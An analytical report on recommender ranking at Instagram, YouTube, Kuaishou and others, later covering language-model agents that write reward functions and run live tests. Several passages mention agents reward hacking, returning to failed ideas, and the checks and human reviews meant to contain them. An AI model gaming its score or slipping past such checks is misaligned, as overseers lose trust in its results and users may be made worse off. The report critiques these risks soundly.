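*Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from Instagram Feed. Engineers still design the terms of the formula, but online Bayesian optimisation sets their weights against a few north star metrics.

Chen and colleagues found that a prediction often reflects the viewer as much as the post. On Instagram, the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often the viewer has liked posts in the past. Likes therefore have a large influence on the whole ranking for someone who likes almost everything, even if they reveal little about which posts that person prefers.

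Chen and colleagues therefore divide each prediction into a baseline, which is what would be expected anyway, and an increment, which is how far the post exceeds it. They keep the original prediction and give the increment its own weight:

score = sum over signals of (raw weight × prediction + increment weight × increment)

They keep the raw prediction because habitual likes are still real engagement, and a widely loved post may deserve to reach many people. The right weight for each part can differ between signals, so the tuning program sets the two weights separately.

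The baseline can come from the viewer's history, from the post's results with other viewers, or from the other posts competing for a place in the same feed. A viewer's own baseline is the same for every post in their feed, so simply subtracting it would have the same effect on the order as raising the raw weight. Instagram uses curved or cut-off functions instead. For sharing a post outside Instagram, the increment is

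prediction × odds of the prediction ÷ (odds of the prediction + odds of the baseline)

where the odds of a probability p are p ÷ (1 − p). These invented cases show the effect:

| Viewer's usual chance of sharing | Predicted chance for this post | Multiplier | Increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.33 | 0.17% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.67 | 1.34% |
| 5% | 2% | 0.28 | 0.56% |

For the viewer who usually shares 1% of posts, the second post is four times as likely to be shared as the first, but its increment is about eight times as large. For a viewer who usually shares 5%, the same 2% prediction produces an increment less than half as large.

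Engineers handle some biases by changing what the model predicts. Long videos take longer to watch, so Instagram trains a model to predict whether a viewer will spend more time on a video than 75% of viewers spend on videos of similar length. Adding a new prediction like this takes more work than adding a term to the formula.

To decide which increments to build, engineers first use past data to check how closely a prediction follows its baseline. They then choose a baseline and a function, and test the new term on users. Chen and colleagues recommend using the first check only to rule out poor candidates, because a close link doesn't mean the formula has room to improve. Many signals also lack a suitable baseline, as fewer than 20% of those in the formula have a matching record of the viewer's past behaviour.

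The researchers tested six terms already developed for Instagram Feed. For each, they compared four versions of the ranking: one with neither the raw prediction nor the increment, one with each alone, and one with both. Each version received 3% of traffic, and the researchers compared results over the same seven days. They judged most terms by the number of sessions and by the behaviour that the term was meant to change. This gave 13 pairs of a term and a metric, including these five:

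| Signal | Metric | Raw only | Increment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing outside Instagram | Sessions | +0.047% | +0.067% | +0.088% |
| Sharing outside Instagram | External shares | +31.32% | +43.63% | +58.97% |
| Time spent, main ranking | Sessions | +0.054% | +0.042% | +0.083% |
| Time spent, main ranking | Posts shown | −0.103% | +0.773% | +0.639% |
| Tapping "See more" | Interest in posts from accounts not followed | +1.241% | +1.495% | +1.929% |

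All the figures are relative to the version with neither part. Judging by point estimates, the version with both parts did better than either part alone in 11 of the 13 pairs. If the three versions had been equally good, this would have happened in four or five pairs by chance, although results for the same term aren't independent. Of the 26 direct comparisons between both parts and one part alone, 17 significantly favoured using both. One significantly favoured the increment alone, on the number of posts shown for the time-spent term. In seven of the 13 pairs, both direct comparisons were significant.

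The session results are the more important evidence, because the version with both parts usually gives more total weight to a signal, and adding weight to external sharing should make people share more. Five of the ten direct comparisons on sessions were significant. A north star gain can also be small compared with the change in behaviour behind it. With the external-sharing term, external shares rose by 59% while sessions rose by less than 0.1%, so a team that looked only at sessions would miss most of the change in how people used the feed.

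Chen and colleagues didn't retune the weights in the versions with only one part. The test therefore shows that neither part was redundant at the current weights, but one part with a retuned weight might still do as well as both. The researchers think this unlikely, because engineers often try raising individual weights and would probably have launched such a change already. They also mention earlier experiments in which the increment increased sessions and a matching change to the raw weight did not, but they give no figures.

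A term's value can also change after launch. One time-spent term was launched after a replicated gain of 0.066% in sessions. About eight weeks later, adding the same increment had an effect of only 0.009%, which was not significant. Chen and colleagues attribute this to later tuning of the other weights. Luck in the original tests could also explain part of the decline.

People still decided which trade-offs to accept. Instagram launched the "See more" term because it raised interest in posts from accounts that viewers didn't follow, although it reduced time spent on the feed by 0.118%. The term had no significant effect on sessions in the later test, so maximising sessions alone would have given no reason to keep it.

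### YouTube's learned ranking function

YouTube replaced most of its hand-written formula with a learned function. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learned Ranking Function* that a formula becomes harder to tune as engineers add signals and parameters. They write that Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou each use a formula and search for its parameters with methods such as Bayesian optimisation or policy gradients (a form of reinforcement learning).

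YouTube's function takes predictions of behaviour, such as the chance of a click and the viewing time after it, along with information about the user and the video's topic. Small neural networks, with roughly 10,000 parameters in total, use these inputs to estimate what will happen if the user sees the video. The aim is to maximise users' total satisfaction with what they watch over time, with later satisfaction given less weight.

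The function assumes that a user goes down a list and, at each video, either clicks, moves on to the next one or leaves the list. For a single objective, it scores each video as follows:

score = chance of a click ÷ (chance of a click + chance of leaving) × lift

The lift is the user's expected future satisfaction if they click minus their expected future satisfaction if they leave. Leaving has some value because the user may find something to watch on another part of YouTube. If the expected satisfaction is 10 after clicking and 8 after leaving, the lift is 2.

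An invented example with two videos shows why the chance of leaving matters:

| | Chance of a click | Chance of leaving | Lift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3 | 1.50 |
| Video B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 2 | 1.67 |

Video B should come first, even though A gets more clicks and has a higher lift. If A is first, the expected lift from the list is 0.20 × 3 + 0.60 × 0.10 × 2 = 0.720, since 60% of users get as far as B. If B is first, the expected lift is 0.10 × 2 + 0.88 × 0.20 × 3 = 0.728, since 88% get as far as A. Wu and colleagues proved that sorting by this score gives the best order if the assumptions about how people use the list are correct.

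YouTube trains the function continuously on what users did over the past few days, using a small share of traffic, such as 1%. It occasionally moves a random video to the top of the list, because otherwise it would have little information about videos it normally ranks low.

The system must also keep secondary objectives above a minimum level. YouTube first gave each a fixed weight in the reward, but the balance shifted when engineers changed the model for other reasons. Suppose a redesign halves the predicted effects on one secondary objective and leaves the others unchanged. With the same weight, that objective would have half as much influence on the ranking, even though nobody had decided to value it less.

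Wu and colleagues solved this by setting a minimum correlation between the combined lift and each secondary reward. They measure the correlation on the randomly promoted videos, because these give a less biased sample. During training, the program keeps adjusting the weights to meet the minimums while changing the primary ranking as little as possible. In the example, it would raise the weight to make up for the smaller predictions. One change to the model's design moved a secondary objective by 13.15% before YouTube introduced this method, and by 1.46% afterwards.

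YouTube tested the function in A/B tests lasting on the order of weeks. Its main measure was a metric of long-term satisfaction:

| Change | Effect on the main metric | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the tuned formula with a simple learned version | +0.21% | 0.04% to 0.38% |
| Adding the chance of leaving the list | +0.66% | 0.60% to 0.72% |
| Treating the value of leaving as zero | −0.46% | 0.43% to 0.49% loss |

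The first row is the only direct comparison with the old formula, which YouTube had tuned with Bayesian optimisation. The learned version did better, but the true gain could be very small. The second change, which people designed, produced a larger gain. An engineer could also have put the chance of leaving into a hand-written formula, so not all of the improvement comes from learning.

The third row shows the risk of optimising one page on its own. When the function gave no value to leaving, satisfaction from recommendations on the watch page rose by 0.2%, but the overall metric fell. The watch page's gain probably came from satisfaction that users would otherwise have found elsewhere on YouTube.

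Feng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reinforcement learning had not yet outperformed Bayesian optimisation for tuning systems. YouTube's result doesn't directly contradict this, because YouTube used reinforcement learning to replace the formula with a trained function, not just to find better weights for it. YouTube also had enough traffic to train that function continuously, while Bayesian optimisation can work with a few dozen tests.

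### What engineers can express, undo and explain

In a plain weighted sum, a comment is worth the same number of likes for every user and every topic. A learned function can treat a long watch as stronger evidence of satisfaction for some kinds of video than for others. Instagram's increments give a formula some of this flexibility, and Chen and colleagues proved that they generally allow rankings that no change to the raw weights could produce. But an engineer has to think of each increment and find a baseline for it, whereas a learned function can use combinations that nobody proposed.

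The formula is easier to change back than a learned function. Instagram's engineers can launch a new term within hours and remove it just as quickly. Facebook could stop rewarding angry reactions by setting their weight to zero. YouTube's learned function has no single weight for a signal, so engineers would have to remove the signal from the inputs and retrain the function. Even then, other inputs might carry some of the same information. Engineers could presumably restore an earlier version, but it would have learned from older behaviour.

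Removing a term from a tuned formula may also leave the other weights suboptimal, because Bayesian optimisation chose them while that term was present. When a team needs to respond quickly to a harmful signal, this is probably a smaller problem than having to retrain the ranking function.

With a formula, an engineer can calculate how many points each signal added to a post's score and see why the post ranked above another. With YouTube's function, the engineer can check the estimated chance of a click, the chance of leaving and the lift. The engineer may learn that a video ranked low because it tends to make people leave, but not how the network arrived at that estimate.

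Automatic tuning also makes a readable formula harder to explain. If the program raises the weight of comments from 5 to 8, engineers know that the new combination did better in tests, but not necessarily why. The higher weight may only make up for a change elsewhere in the formula, so it doesn't mean that users value comments more. Ax can estimate how much each parameter affects the chosen metrics, and resetting unimportant parameters leaves fewer changes to explain.

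YouTube's function has far fewer weights for people to set, but engineers still define the satisfaction reward, choose the secondary objectives and use live experiments to tune how strongly to protect them.

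## Letting language-model agents write the reward function at YouTube

YouTube's engineers wrote the reward behind the learned ranking function by hand. Such a reward combines signals like viewing time, survey answers and return visits. A tuning program can adjust the constants in the formula, but it can't add new signals or change how the formula combines them. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube in which language-model agents do both. The agents also change the structure of the ranking model and the algorithm that trains it. Google researchers posted the paper in February, and four of its five authors had worked on the learned ranking function.

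### Choosing a reward by its effects

The agents work on a problem with two levels. At the lower level, ordinary training software fits a ranking model to a given reward. At the upper level, someone or something chooses the reward, along with the model's structure and training algorithm. If Φ stands for all of these choices and θ for the parameters of the ranking model, the two levels are:

θ*(Φ) = the θ that gives the lowest training loss under Φ

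Φ* = the Φ for which the trained model θ*(Φ) gives the best expected north star metrics, within limits such as training cost

Training loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the rewards in the log. Suppose one reward counts every minute watched, and another counts only minutes from videos the user finishes. The lower level trains one model on each reward. The upper level then compares how users respond to the two models and keeps the reward whose model does better on the north star metrics.

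Training typically takes hours, but the north star metrics are noisy and take days or weeks to respond. The company therefore needs a faster way to discard poor rewards. Training loss is the obvious candidate because the software already calculates it.

Training loss can't be used to compare two rewards, because the model is predicting different numbers for each. It works for comparing two training algorithms, since both try to predict the same numbers. Suppose a model's predictions of viewing time are wrong by 3 minutes on every video. The squared error is 9 when the reward is in minutes and 0.0025 when it is in hours, although both versions put the videos in the same order. A reward of 1 for every video would bring the loss down to zero and teach the model nothing about what to recommend. In a more realistic example from Wang and colleagues, a model that predicts only clicks will have a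 lower loss than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction, because satisfaction is harder to predict. Choosing rewards by their loss would therefore favour those that ignore satisfaction.

### From a query to a live test

The search for a new reward begins with the Offline Agent, which works on past data. The researchers give its language model a long prompt containing the current reward code, a description of the logged data, the metrics to improve and the limits to respect. The prompt also assigns each version of the agent to the reward, the model's structure or the training algorithm, because a single agent with the whole codebase in its prompt tended to lose track and invent things.

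The reward version can write and run database queries on user logs. For example, it might check whether people who interact with the page during a video are more likely to return than people who just let it play. It uses results like these to form a hypothesis about a signal that the current reward misses. It then proposes a code change, briefly explains why the change might help, and starts training a ranking model on the new reward.

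To score the trained model, the agent uses a measure that stays the same whichever reward the model learned from. One example is the correlation between the model's predictions and whether users went on to watch the video for a long time. In this invented case, model A's reward is in minutes and model B's is on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Long watch? | Model A's prediction | Model B's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
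| Video 1 | Yes | 4 | 0.5 |
| Video 2 | No | 6 | 0.2 |
| Video 3 | Yes | 5 | 0.6 |
| Video 4 | No | 1 | 0.3 |
| Correlation with long watches | | 0.27 | 0.95 |

Units don't affect the correlation, so it gives a fair comparison where losses would not. The agent would keep B. Wang and colleagues mention correlations with return visits or repeat viewing as alternatives, but they don't state which measure they used for the reward that YouTube launched.

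The choice of measure matters because a reward that fails this stage never reaches a live test. If the measure is long watches, a reward that led people to shorter videos they valued more would probably score badly and be rejected before the north star metrics could show that it was better. The measure can also favour a model whose predictions mostly reflect viewers' habits, as with likes on Instagram. Such a model could have a high correlation across all users yet be poor at choosing between two videos for the same person.

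A second agent, the Online Agent, takes the candidates that pass and ranks the whole pool using their offline scores and the live results of earlier candidates. New candidates near the top go into full training and then receive a share of YouTube's real traffic. Candidates already in a live test continue if they are still near the top; otherwise, the agent ends their tests and frees the computers. The system also runs automated checks on new models and monitors the live traffic.

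Both agents use an "experiment journal", which records each change to the code with its offline and live results. Without it, the language model would retain nothing from one day's run to the next. A reward that raised the offline score but had no effect on users stays in the journal, so later prompts include it as a failure.

When the researchers asked the model for a complete configuration file, it often left out necessary parts or made syntax errors, so they switched to asking only for the changes. Changes are also short enough that about 100 past trials fit into each prompt. When the journal was empty, the agent proposed textbook improvements. Without an explicit instruction to explore, it made tiny adjustments, such as trying a learning rate of 0.11 after 0.1. The prompt therefore specifies how many proposals should explore new ideas, how many should build on known successes and how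 many should be more inventive.

### The new reward

The reward that came out of this process keeps the engineers' formula and multiplies it by a new factor:

old reward = (A + B) × C

new reward = f × (A + B) × C

Wang and colleagues describe the factor as a signal of whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. They print its code with the important parts removed. What remains has this form:

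f = the larger of a hidden value and 1 − (x ÷ another hidden value)

Here x is a hidden measurement, which the code sets to zero if it is negative or missing. If the first hidden value is a constant below 1 and the second is positive, f can't exceed 1. The factor then leaves some rewards unchanged and reduces others, so x presumably measures some kind of inactivity.

To illustrate such a factor with invented numbers, suppose that x is the number of minutes since the user last touched the screen, the first hidden value is 0.2 and the second is 30. A recommendation that earned 10 under the old reward would now earn the following:

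| Minutes since the last touch | Factor f | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 24 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 2 |
| No record | 1.0 | 10 |

A factor like this could be good for users. If someone falls asleep while videos keep playing, the old reward might count those hours as a success, while the new one would mostly ignore them. But someone who plays a lecture while cooking is also inactive by this definition, and may value the lecture more than anything they tap on. If x instead depended on how soon the user clicked on something else, the factor would favour restless browsing. The published code doesn't show which of these versions is closest to what YouTube launched.

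How the reward function handles missing data is also worth checking. If some devices don't record the measurement, viewing on those devices keeps its full reward, and the ranking model may learn to favour whatever people watch there. YouTube may have dealt with this in the hidden part of the code or elsewhere.

The old formula did not contain x, so changing its constants could not have produced the new formula. This supports the researchers' argument that a numerical search over an existing formula would have missed it. Bayesian optimisation could have set the constants if an engineer had first thought to add x.

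The agents also tuned four constants in the reward, this time without an offline score. The Online Agent tried different values directly on users and found a successful combination in two weeks. Engineers had spent several months on the same constants without finding values that improved both main metrics.

### How large the gains were

YouTube judged each change by one metric for the whole service and another for the part where the change applied. The table gives the results for the page where people watch videos, with 95% confidence intervals.

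| Change | YouTube-level metric | Watch-page metric |
|---|---|---|
| Reward: new factor | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Reward: four tuned constants | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |
| New training algorithm | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Training made 4 times faster | −0.01% (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.06% (−0.02 to 0.13) |
| Training made a further 2 times faster | +0.01% (−0.03 to 0.05) | +0.09% (0.04 to 0.15) |
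| New model structure | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refinement of that structure | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |

Both reward changes improved both metrics by more than chance would easily explain. The effects are small, as is normal for a mature system. If the YouTube-level metric were viewing time, a gain of 0.05% would be 1.8 extra seconds per hour. If it were the number of daily users, the same gain would be 500 more people per million.

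The gains on the watch page were three to four times as large as those for YouTube as a whole. This may be partly because the watch page accounts for only some of what people do on YouTube, so the same improvement is a smaller percentage of the total. Some of the gain may also have come at the expense of other pages, as had happened when the learned ranking function gave no value to leaving the watch page. The refinement of the model's structure could be an example, since it improved the watch-page metric with no detectable benefit overall. The two reward changes also raised the YouTube-level metric, which is evidence that their watch-page gains didn't come only from other pages.

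Wang and colleagues' reward results don't support their conclusion that the biggest opportunities in a mature system lie in new structures and new reward logic that numerical tuning could never find. Tuning four constants did at least as well as adding the new factor, and the intervals for the two changes overlap on both metrics. The evidence is stronger for model structure. On a second YouTube page, a new structure raised the page's own metric by 1.10% and the YouTube-level metric by 0.08%, while a new training algorithm raised them by 0.16% and 0.03%. The researchers present the second page as evidence that the system transfers to new settings, but they list no reward change there. The evidence for agents as reward designers therefore comes from two changes to one page.

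They also compared the agents' improvements with all manual launches on the same page over the previous six months. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the manual launches on the YouTube-level metric and 73% on the watch-page metric. If the agents were only as good as the engineers, we would expect about 50%.

This comparison slightly favours the agents. If it covers the seven changes in the table, and they were really no better or worse than typical manual launches, their average would still vary by chance by about 11 percentage points either way. A result of 64% would therefore be unremarkable, while 73% would be fairly unusual. The researchers don't report how many manual launches there were or what they were for. An engineer may accept no gain in the metrics from a change meant to save computing power, and the same applies to the agents' two improvements in training speed.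 The comparison also leaves out unsuccessful experiments by both engineers and agents.

### Better ideas or more attempts

The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, while people working manually run between one and ten. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, or roughly $8 per experiment at 100 experiments a week. That figure excludes the cost of training and testing the ranking models, which is the same per model whether an agent or a person proposed it. A team that runs ten times as many experiments therefore needs about ten times the computing for training and testing. The researchers count engineers' time per experiment as zero, which leaves out the time people spend supplying ideas and reviewing results.

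Wang and colleagues argue that the agents do more than increase the number of reward functions tried. They report that on the order of 100 signals and combinations could go into the reward, and that engineers often spend months refining one area when there is a better option in another. Unlike a numerical search, a language model can read the names and descriptions of the signals, consider what each might indicate about a user, and query the logs before any training run.

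Simple arithmetic makes the argument plausible. If there were 100 separate signals, there would be 4,950 possible pairs. Trying every pair would take nine and a half years at ten experiments a week, and about one year at 100 a week. There would be 161,700 combinations of three signals, so even the agents would have to rely on judgement about which to try. An agent would save a great deal of time if it could recognise half of the combinations as pointless, for instance because two signals measure nearly the same thing.

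The reported results don't show whether the improvements came from this kind of judgement or from the larger number of attempts. To find out, YouTube would need to give engineers, or a simpler program, the same number of experiments as the agents and compare the best rewards each found. The tuning of the four constants comes closest to such a comparison, since engineers had already tried for months. But the researchers don't report trying Bayesian optimisation on these constants, although it is designed for problems of this kind and Facebook had used it to tune 13 parameters at once.

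The researchers tested which parts of the system matter by removing or changing one at a time. Each version of the agent made 70 proposals in each of six separate runs. The scores below are standardised losses, so lower is better.

| Version of the agent | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full system with Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.84 | −1.70 to −0.01 |
| Only the five best past trials in the prompt | −0.72 | −1.49 to 0.05 |
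| No instruction to act as an expert | −0.52 | −1.43 to 0.38 |
| Past trials in order of date, not of loss | 0.06 | −0.93 to 1.05 |
| Only the single best past trial | 0.11 | −0.76 to 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model | 0.85 | 0.66 to 1.05 |
| No past trials | 1.05 | 0.94 to 1.16 |

The larger model and the record of past trials clearly helped. The other differences are uncertain. Wang and colleagues say the instruction to act as an expert is critical, but the interval for the system without it covers most of the interval for the full system. With only six runs of each version, the test could easily have missed a real effect or shown one that doesn't exist.

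All of these runs searched for a better training algorithm, not a better reward. The researchers could score them by training loss, which would have been meaningless for comparing rewards. Searching for a training algorithm is also easier in one respect, because the agent finds out within hours whether a proposal worked. A stronger model and a fuller record would probably help with rewards too, but a model that chooses learning rates well may still be poor at judging what viewing behaviour means.

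### What people still do

Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end, although the researchers call the system end-to-end autonomous. The engineers can also add instructions along the way, for instance to direct the agent towards an area that recent results have made more interesting. It isn't clear how specific the initial idea for the new reward was. An idea such as "look for signals of active use" would leave the agent much less to discover than "improve the reward".

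People also set the goals in the prompt, which lists the online metrics to improve in order of importance and gives guardrails, such as keeping the rise in a certain metric to 1% or less. The order can determine which reward the Online Agent chooses. For example, if one reward raises viewing time by 0.2% and leaves survey satisfaction unchanged, and another raises satisfaction by 0.2% and leaves viewing time unchanged, the agent can only use that order to choose between them.

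Wang and colleagues present the guardrails in the prompt as protection against reward hacking, or raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. These instructions can steer the agent away from proposals that look risky, but a new reward's effect on a metric can't be known until users have seen the results. The main protection therefore has to come from monitoring live tests and from the engineers' review. *AutoLR* (2026) describes another agent-run system for improving recommendations. To guard against reward hacking, it uses a controller with fixed rules, and each proposal has to pass checks that the language model can't bypass.

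The division of work also means that some users see a ranking trained on an agent's reward before any engineer has to look at it. Each live test reaches only a share of users, and companies have long tested changes on people without telling them, but an engineer who writes a reward by hand has at least thought about what it encourages. When the agents produce 100 experiments a week, reviewers will mostly see a brief explanation, a few lines of code and a table of metrics for each one, so they can catch a harm only if it shows up there.

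### Satisfaction or engagement

Wang and colleagues repeatedly state that the goal is long-term user satisfaction, and they claim that the agents' rewards align with it better than the old ones did. In their abstract, they describe the same rewards as targeting "long-term user engagement" and the north star measures as "business metrics". User satisfaction, engagement and business metrics overlap as goals, but they are not the same.

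The paper doesn't name the two metrics in its results. If the YouTube-level metric is based on surveys that ask people how they feel about what they watched, the 0.05% gain is direct, though small, evidence for the claim about satisfaction. If it counts viewing time or daily users, the evidence is much weaker. The same team called its main measure for the learned ranking function a metric of long-term satisfaction. This may suggest that the YouTube-level metric is based on surveys, but the team didn't explain how it calculated the ranking measure either.

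The offline evidence mostly measures engagement. The researchers' main example of an offline score is correlation with long watches, which they justify by saying that people watch longer when content is engaging. The alternatives they mention, return visits and repeat viewing, also measure use. A reward can include survey answers, but the researchers report no survey results for either reward change.

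The published results also include no separate measure of user welfare, such as whether people regretted the time they had spent, complained more often or saw more misleading videos. Facebook needed such a measure to see the benefit of no longer rewarding angry reactions. If one of YouTube's new rewards made misleading videos more common, the published results would not show it. YouTube may well track such measures internally, and the prompt's guardrails could include some of them.

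The evidence also falls short of the claim on timing. The agents found the four tuned constants in two weeks, so they could only have chosen the values for their effects within that time. The researchers don't report how long the tests of the two reward changes ran, or whether the gains lasted.

Engineers at the platforms have also chosen targets by short tests and unnamed metrics, so these problems are not specific to rewards that agents write. The method can also be used for targets other than engagement. If YouTube put a good measure of regret or well-being at the top of the list, the agents could search the logs for signals that predict it, and might find some that engineers had overlooked. The concern is that a faster and wider search is more likely to exploit the metric's flaws. Agents that try hundreds of rewards are more likely than an engineer who tries five in a month to find one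 that raises the metric while making people worse off, and the system will then rank that reward near the top.

### Newer models and later reports

Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so the results come from an older model. The large gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Flash model suggests that better models would search more effectively. *MLE Agents* (2026), a later paper about agents that do similar engineering work, still treats YouTube's system as its closest comparison at industrial scale and describes no newer version.

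Google has since reported much larger gains from agents on another part of a recommender system. In *RecEvolve*, Pan, Bhadury and colleagues (2026) let an agent system modify a retrieval model, which selects the candidates that a ranking model then orders. The changes produced gains of about 20% on an offline measure of how high relevant items rank and 3.77% in "user satisfaction" in live traffic. The 3.77% gain is about 75 times the YouTube-level gain from the new reward, but the two figures may measure entirely different things. The agents were also improving the model's structure rather than choosing its optimisation target.

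Pan and colleagues, whose agents had a fixed score to improve, ran into problems including reward hacking and agents returning to ideas that had already failed. An agent that writes the reward function has more room for reward hacking, because it changes the score that the ranking model learns from. YouTube's system limits this risk by judging every reward on metrics that the agent can't edit, so the protection depends on how good those metrics are.

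The best reward can also change as a model trains, as *RHyVE* (2026) found for a set of rewards written by language models for an object-manipulation task. No single schedule for switching between rewards was best in every case. Object manipulation is very different from video recommendation, but the same problem could arise at YouTube because its agents keep changing the structure and training of the ranking model that learns from the reward. A reward that performed best with one version of the model may need to be tested again with the next.

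## What people still decide in other agent-run systems

YouTube's agents can rewrite the reward function, but people choose the metrics that decide whether a new reward succeeds. Other companies described agent-run recommender systems in 2026 that divide the work between people and agents differently. Kuaishou has two. *AgentX* (Lao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) works mainly on its video feed, and *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for shopping videos that it developed with the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's use of agents to tune Discover, its feed of recommended content. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) covers payment and wealth-management products at Tencent, which are not social feeds. *AutoLR* is NetEase's system for DASHEN, its gaming-community app.

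| System | Who sets the goal | What the agents may change | Who can stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentX | The person who makes the request | Ranking formulas, settings and models | People who review ideas, create the test and authorise the rollout |
| A/B Agent | The person who makes the request | Ranking strategies and their settings | Reviewers, but only for risks to the system |
| AgenticRecTune | Engineers, in written instructions | Weights and thresholds | Engineers, before each live test |
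| RecSys Factory | Business teams | Steps within fixed procedures; it only advises on item weights | The operator who makes the change |
| AutoLR | The person who makes the request | Model code and training methods | Engineers who choose the live tests, then a launch review |

None of these agents chooses the north star metric. Meta's Ranking Engineer Agent doesn't seem to either. *AutoLR* describes it as having one part that plans ad-ranking experiments and another that runs them over days or weeks. The systems differ more in how far agents can change the ranking rule and in how much a launch may harm other metrics.

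### From a request to a launch at Kuaishou

AgentX starts with a request from a person, such as raising watch time while keeping other measures stable. The Brainstorm Agent writes down the main objective, the guardrails and the changes it must not make. It then generates ideas in batches, using past experiments, documentation of the ranking system, data queries and research papers. Each idea gains points for fitting the objective, being feasible and having good evidence, and loses points for risk. A separate agent checks the ideas and can mark at most two per round as ready. A person can then approve, revise, defer or reject them.

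The Developing Agent writes the code. Kuaishou found that language models invented plausible names for data fields, and that code with a wrong name could run normally while reading meaningless data. The agent must therefore look up every field before using it. It must also put each new feature behind a switch that is off by default.

The Evaluation Agent monitors the A/B test and gives a verdict of keep, extend or discard. To get a "keep" verdict, a change must raise the main objective by a minimum amount, reach statistical significance and pass the guardrail checks. It also records why other changes failed, so that later rounds can avoid them.

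AgentX also revises its agents' instructions. An evaluator reads records of past runs and diagnoses what went wrong, for example that proposals didn't cite evidence. Another agent then edits the responsible agent's instructions. AgentX tests the old and new instructions on the same tasks and keeps the edit only if the score improves. The edit must also preserve the limits on tools and the requirement for human review. Over five rounds, the score for one idea-generating agent rose from 75% to 98%. The evaluator scored how well the agent prepared its proposals, so the increase doesn't show that users responded better to the resulting changes.

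Kuaishou ran three copies of AgentX for three weeks. Of 374 ideas, 106 passed review, 100 reached a live test and 10 qualified for full launch. Eight were for the main feed, where Lao and colleagues report a combined gain of 0.561% in time spent in the app. The other two were for a commercial service and brought in more than RMB 100 million in annualised revenue. These are the company's own figures, given without confidence intervals.

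The gains may be smaller than they look. If all 100 tested changes had been worthless, two or three would still have shown a significant rise at the 5% level. AgentX's minimum effect should exclude some of these, but luck could still have helped a few of the ten. Adding up the results of winning tests also tends to overstate their combined effect. The annualised revenue figure assumes that the gains would last, which a three-week deployment couldn't show.

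Kuaishou also compared each copy of AgentX with an engineer working in the usual way:

| Per worker | AgentX | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments running at once | 12 | 1.5 |
| Launchable changes per week | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| Gain in app time per week | 0.0623% | 0.0167% |
| Share of ideas that became launchable | 2.7% | 5.1% |

The engineer's weekly gain works out to about 0.21% per launchable change, while AgentX's eight changes to the main feed averaged about 0.07%. AgentX gained more overall because it produced many more changes. Between the first and third weeks, its concurrent experiments rose from 15 to 60, but its launchable changes rose only from two a week to five.

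Few of the 268 rejected ideas failed review because they seemed bad. Of the total, 64.7% needed a setting that another experiment was using or had reserved, and 14.5% needed data that the system didn't have. Only 1.2%, or about three ideas, failed mainly because of a weak hypothesis or a risk to the guardrails. The number of weak ideas may be higher, because Kuaishou recorded only one reason for each rejection and gave priority to conflicts over settings. Lao and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is operational. If Kuaishou removes it, many more ideas will reach live tests, and the guardrails will have to catch more harmful ones.

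### How AgentX changed a ranking formula

One of AgentX's projects shows how far it can change the ranking rule without changing the goal. The goal was to increase watch time on the main feed while keeping the number of videos shown stable. The Brainstorm Agent proposed giving more weight to what people do after watching a video, such as sharing, saving or replaying it. The Developing Agent added this to the formula:

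first score = relevance-based score × (1 + β × P)

P combines the predictions for these later actions, and β sets how much they count. In the live test, per-capita watch time rose by only 0.034% and a separate measure, user watch time, by 0.021%. The Evaluation Agent rated these gains as unreliable. The number of active devices fell by 0.023%, and the variety of videos watched also fell slightly. The agent's tentative explanation was that the formula was rewarding bait along with good videos.

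In the next round, the agents changed the formula to:

second score = duration-based score × (1 + βᵤ × the larger of P − τ and 0)

The threshold τ removes the bonus from videos with a low P, and βᵤ varies with how active the user is. Suppose β and βᵤ are both 0.5 and τ is 0.3. The first formula multiplies the score of a video with a P of 0.2 by 1.10, while the second gives it no bonus. For a video with a P of 0.6, the multiplier falls from 1.30 to 1.15.

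The second formula raised user watch time by 0.071% and the number of videos shown by 0.118%. Lao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the threshold, the variable weight and the new base score. But the agents made these changes together, so the test can't show which helped. The new base score, which is based on duration, might well have increased watch time without the other two. The threshold also doesn't clearly solve the problem of bait, since a post that baits people into sharing it will have a high P. Lao and colleagues say measures of user experience remained stable, but they don't give new figures for active devices or variety.

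The agents had changed which signals entered the formula and how much they counted for different users. Facebook's staff once made these choices by hand. The person who made the request had specified only the result to aim for.

### When a gain can pay for a loss

AgentX has several ways to let a change through even if one of its guardrail metrics falls. For example, each part of the business, such as advertising or live streaming, has its own guardrails, and an experiment only has to meet those of its own area and a few shared measures of stability.

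AgentX also combines several business objectives into one score based on lifetime value, the value a company expects from a user over time. A gain on one objective can offset a loss on another. A severe loss still blocks the launch, but if the loss is moderate, a person reviews the change. If the gain is large enough, the change can then go ahead through an exception process.

Kuaishou doesn't publish the weights in its score, so here is an invented example:

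| Measure | Change | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.40% | 1 | +0.40 |
| Revenue | +0.20% | 0.5 | +0.10 |
| Users who return the next week | −0.15% | 2 | −0.30 |
| Combined score | | | +0.20 |

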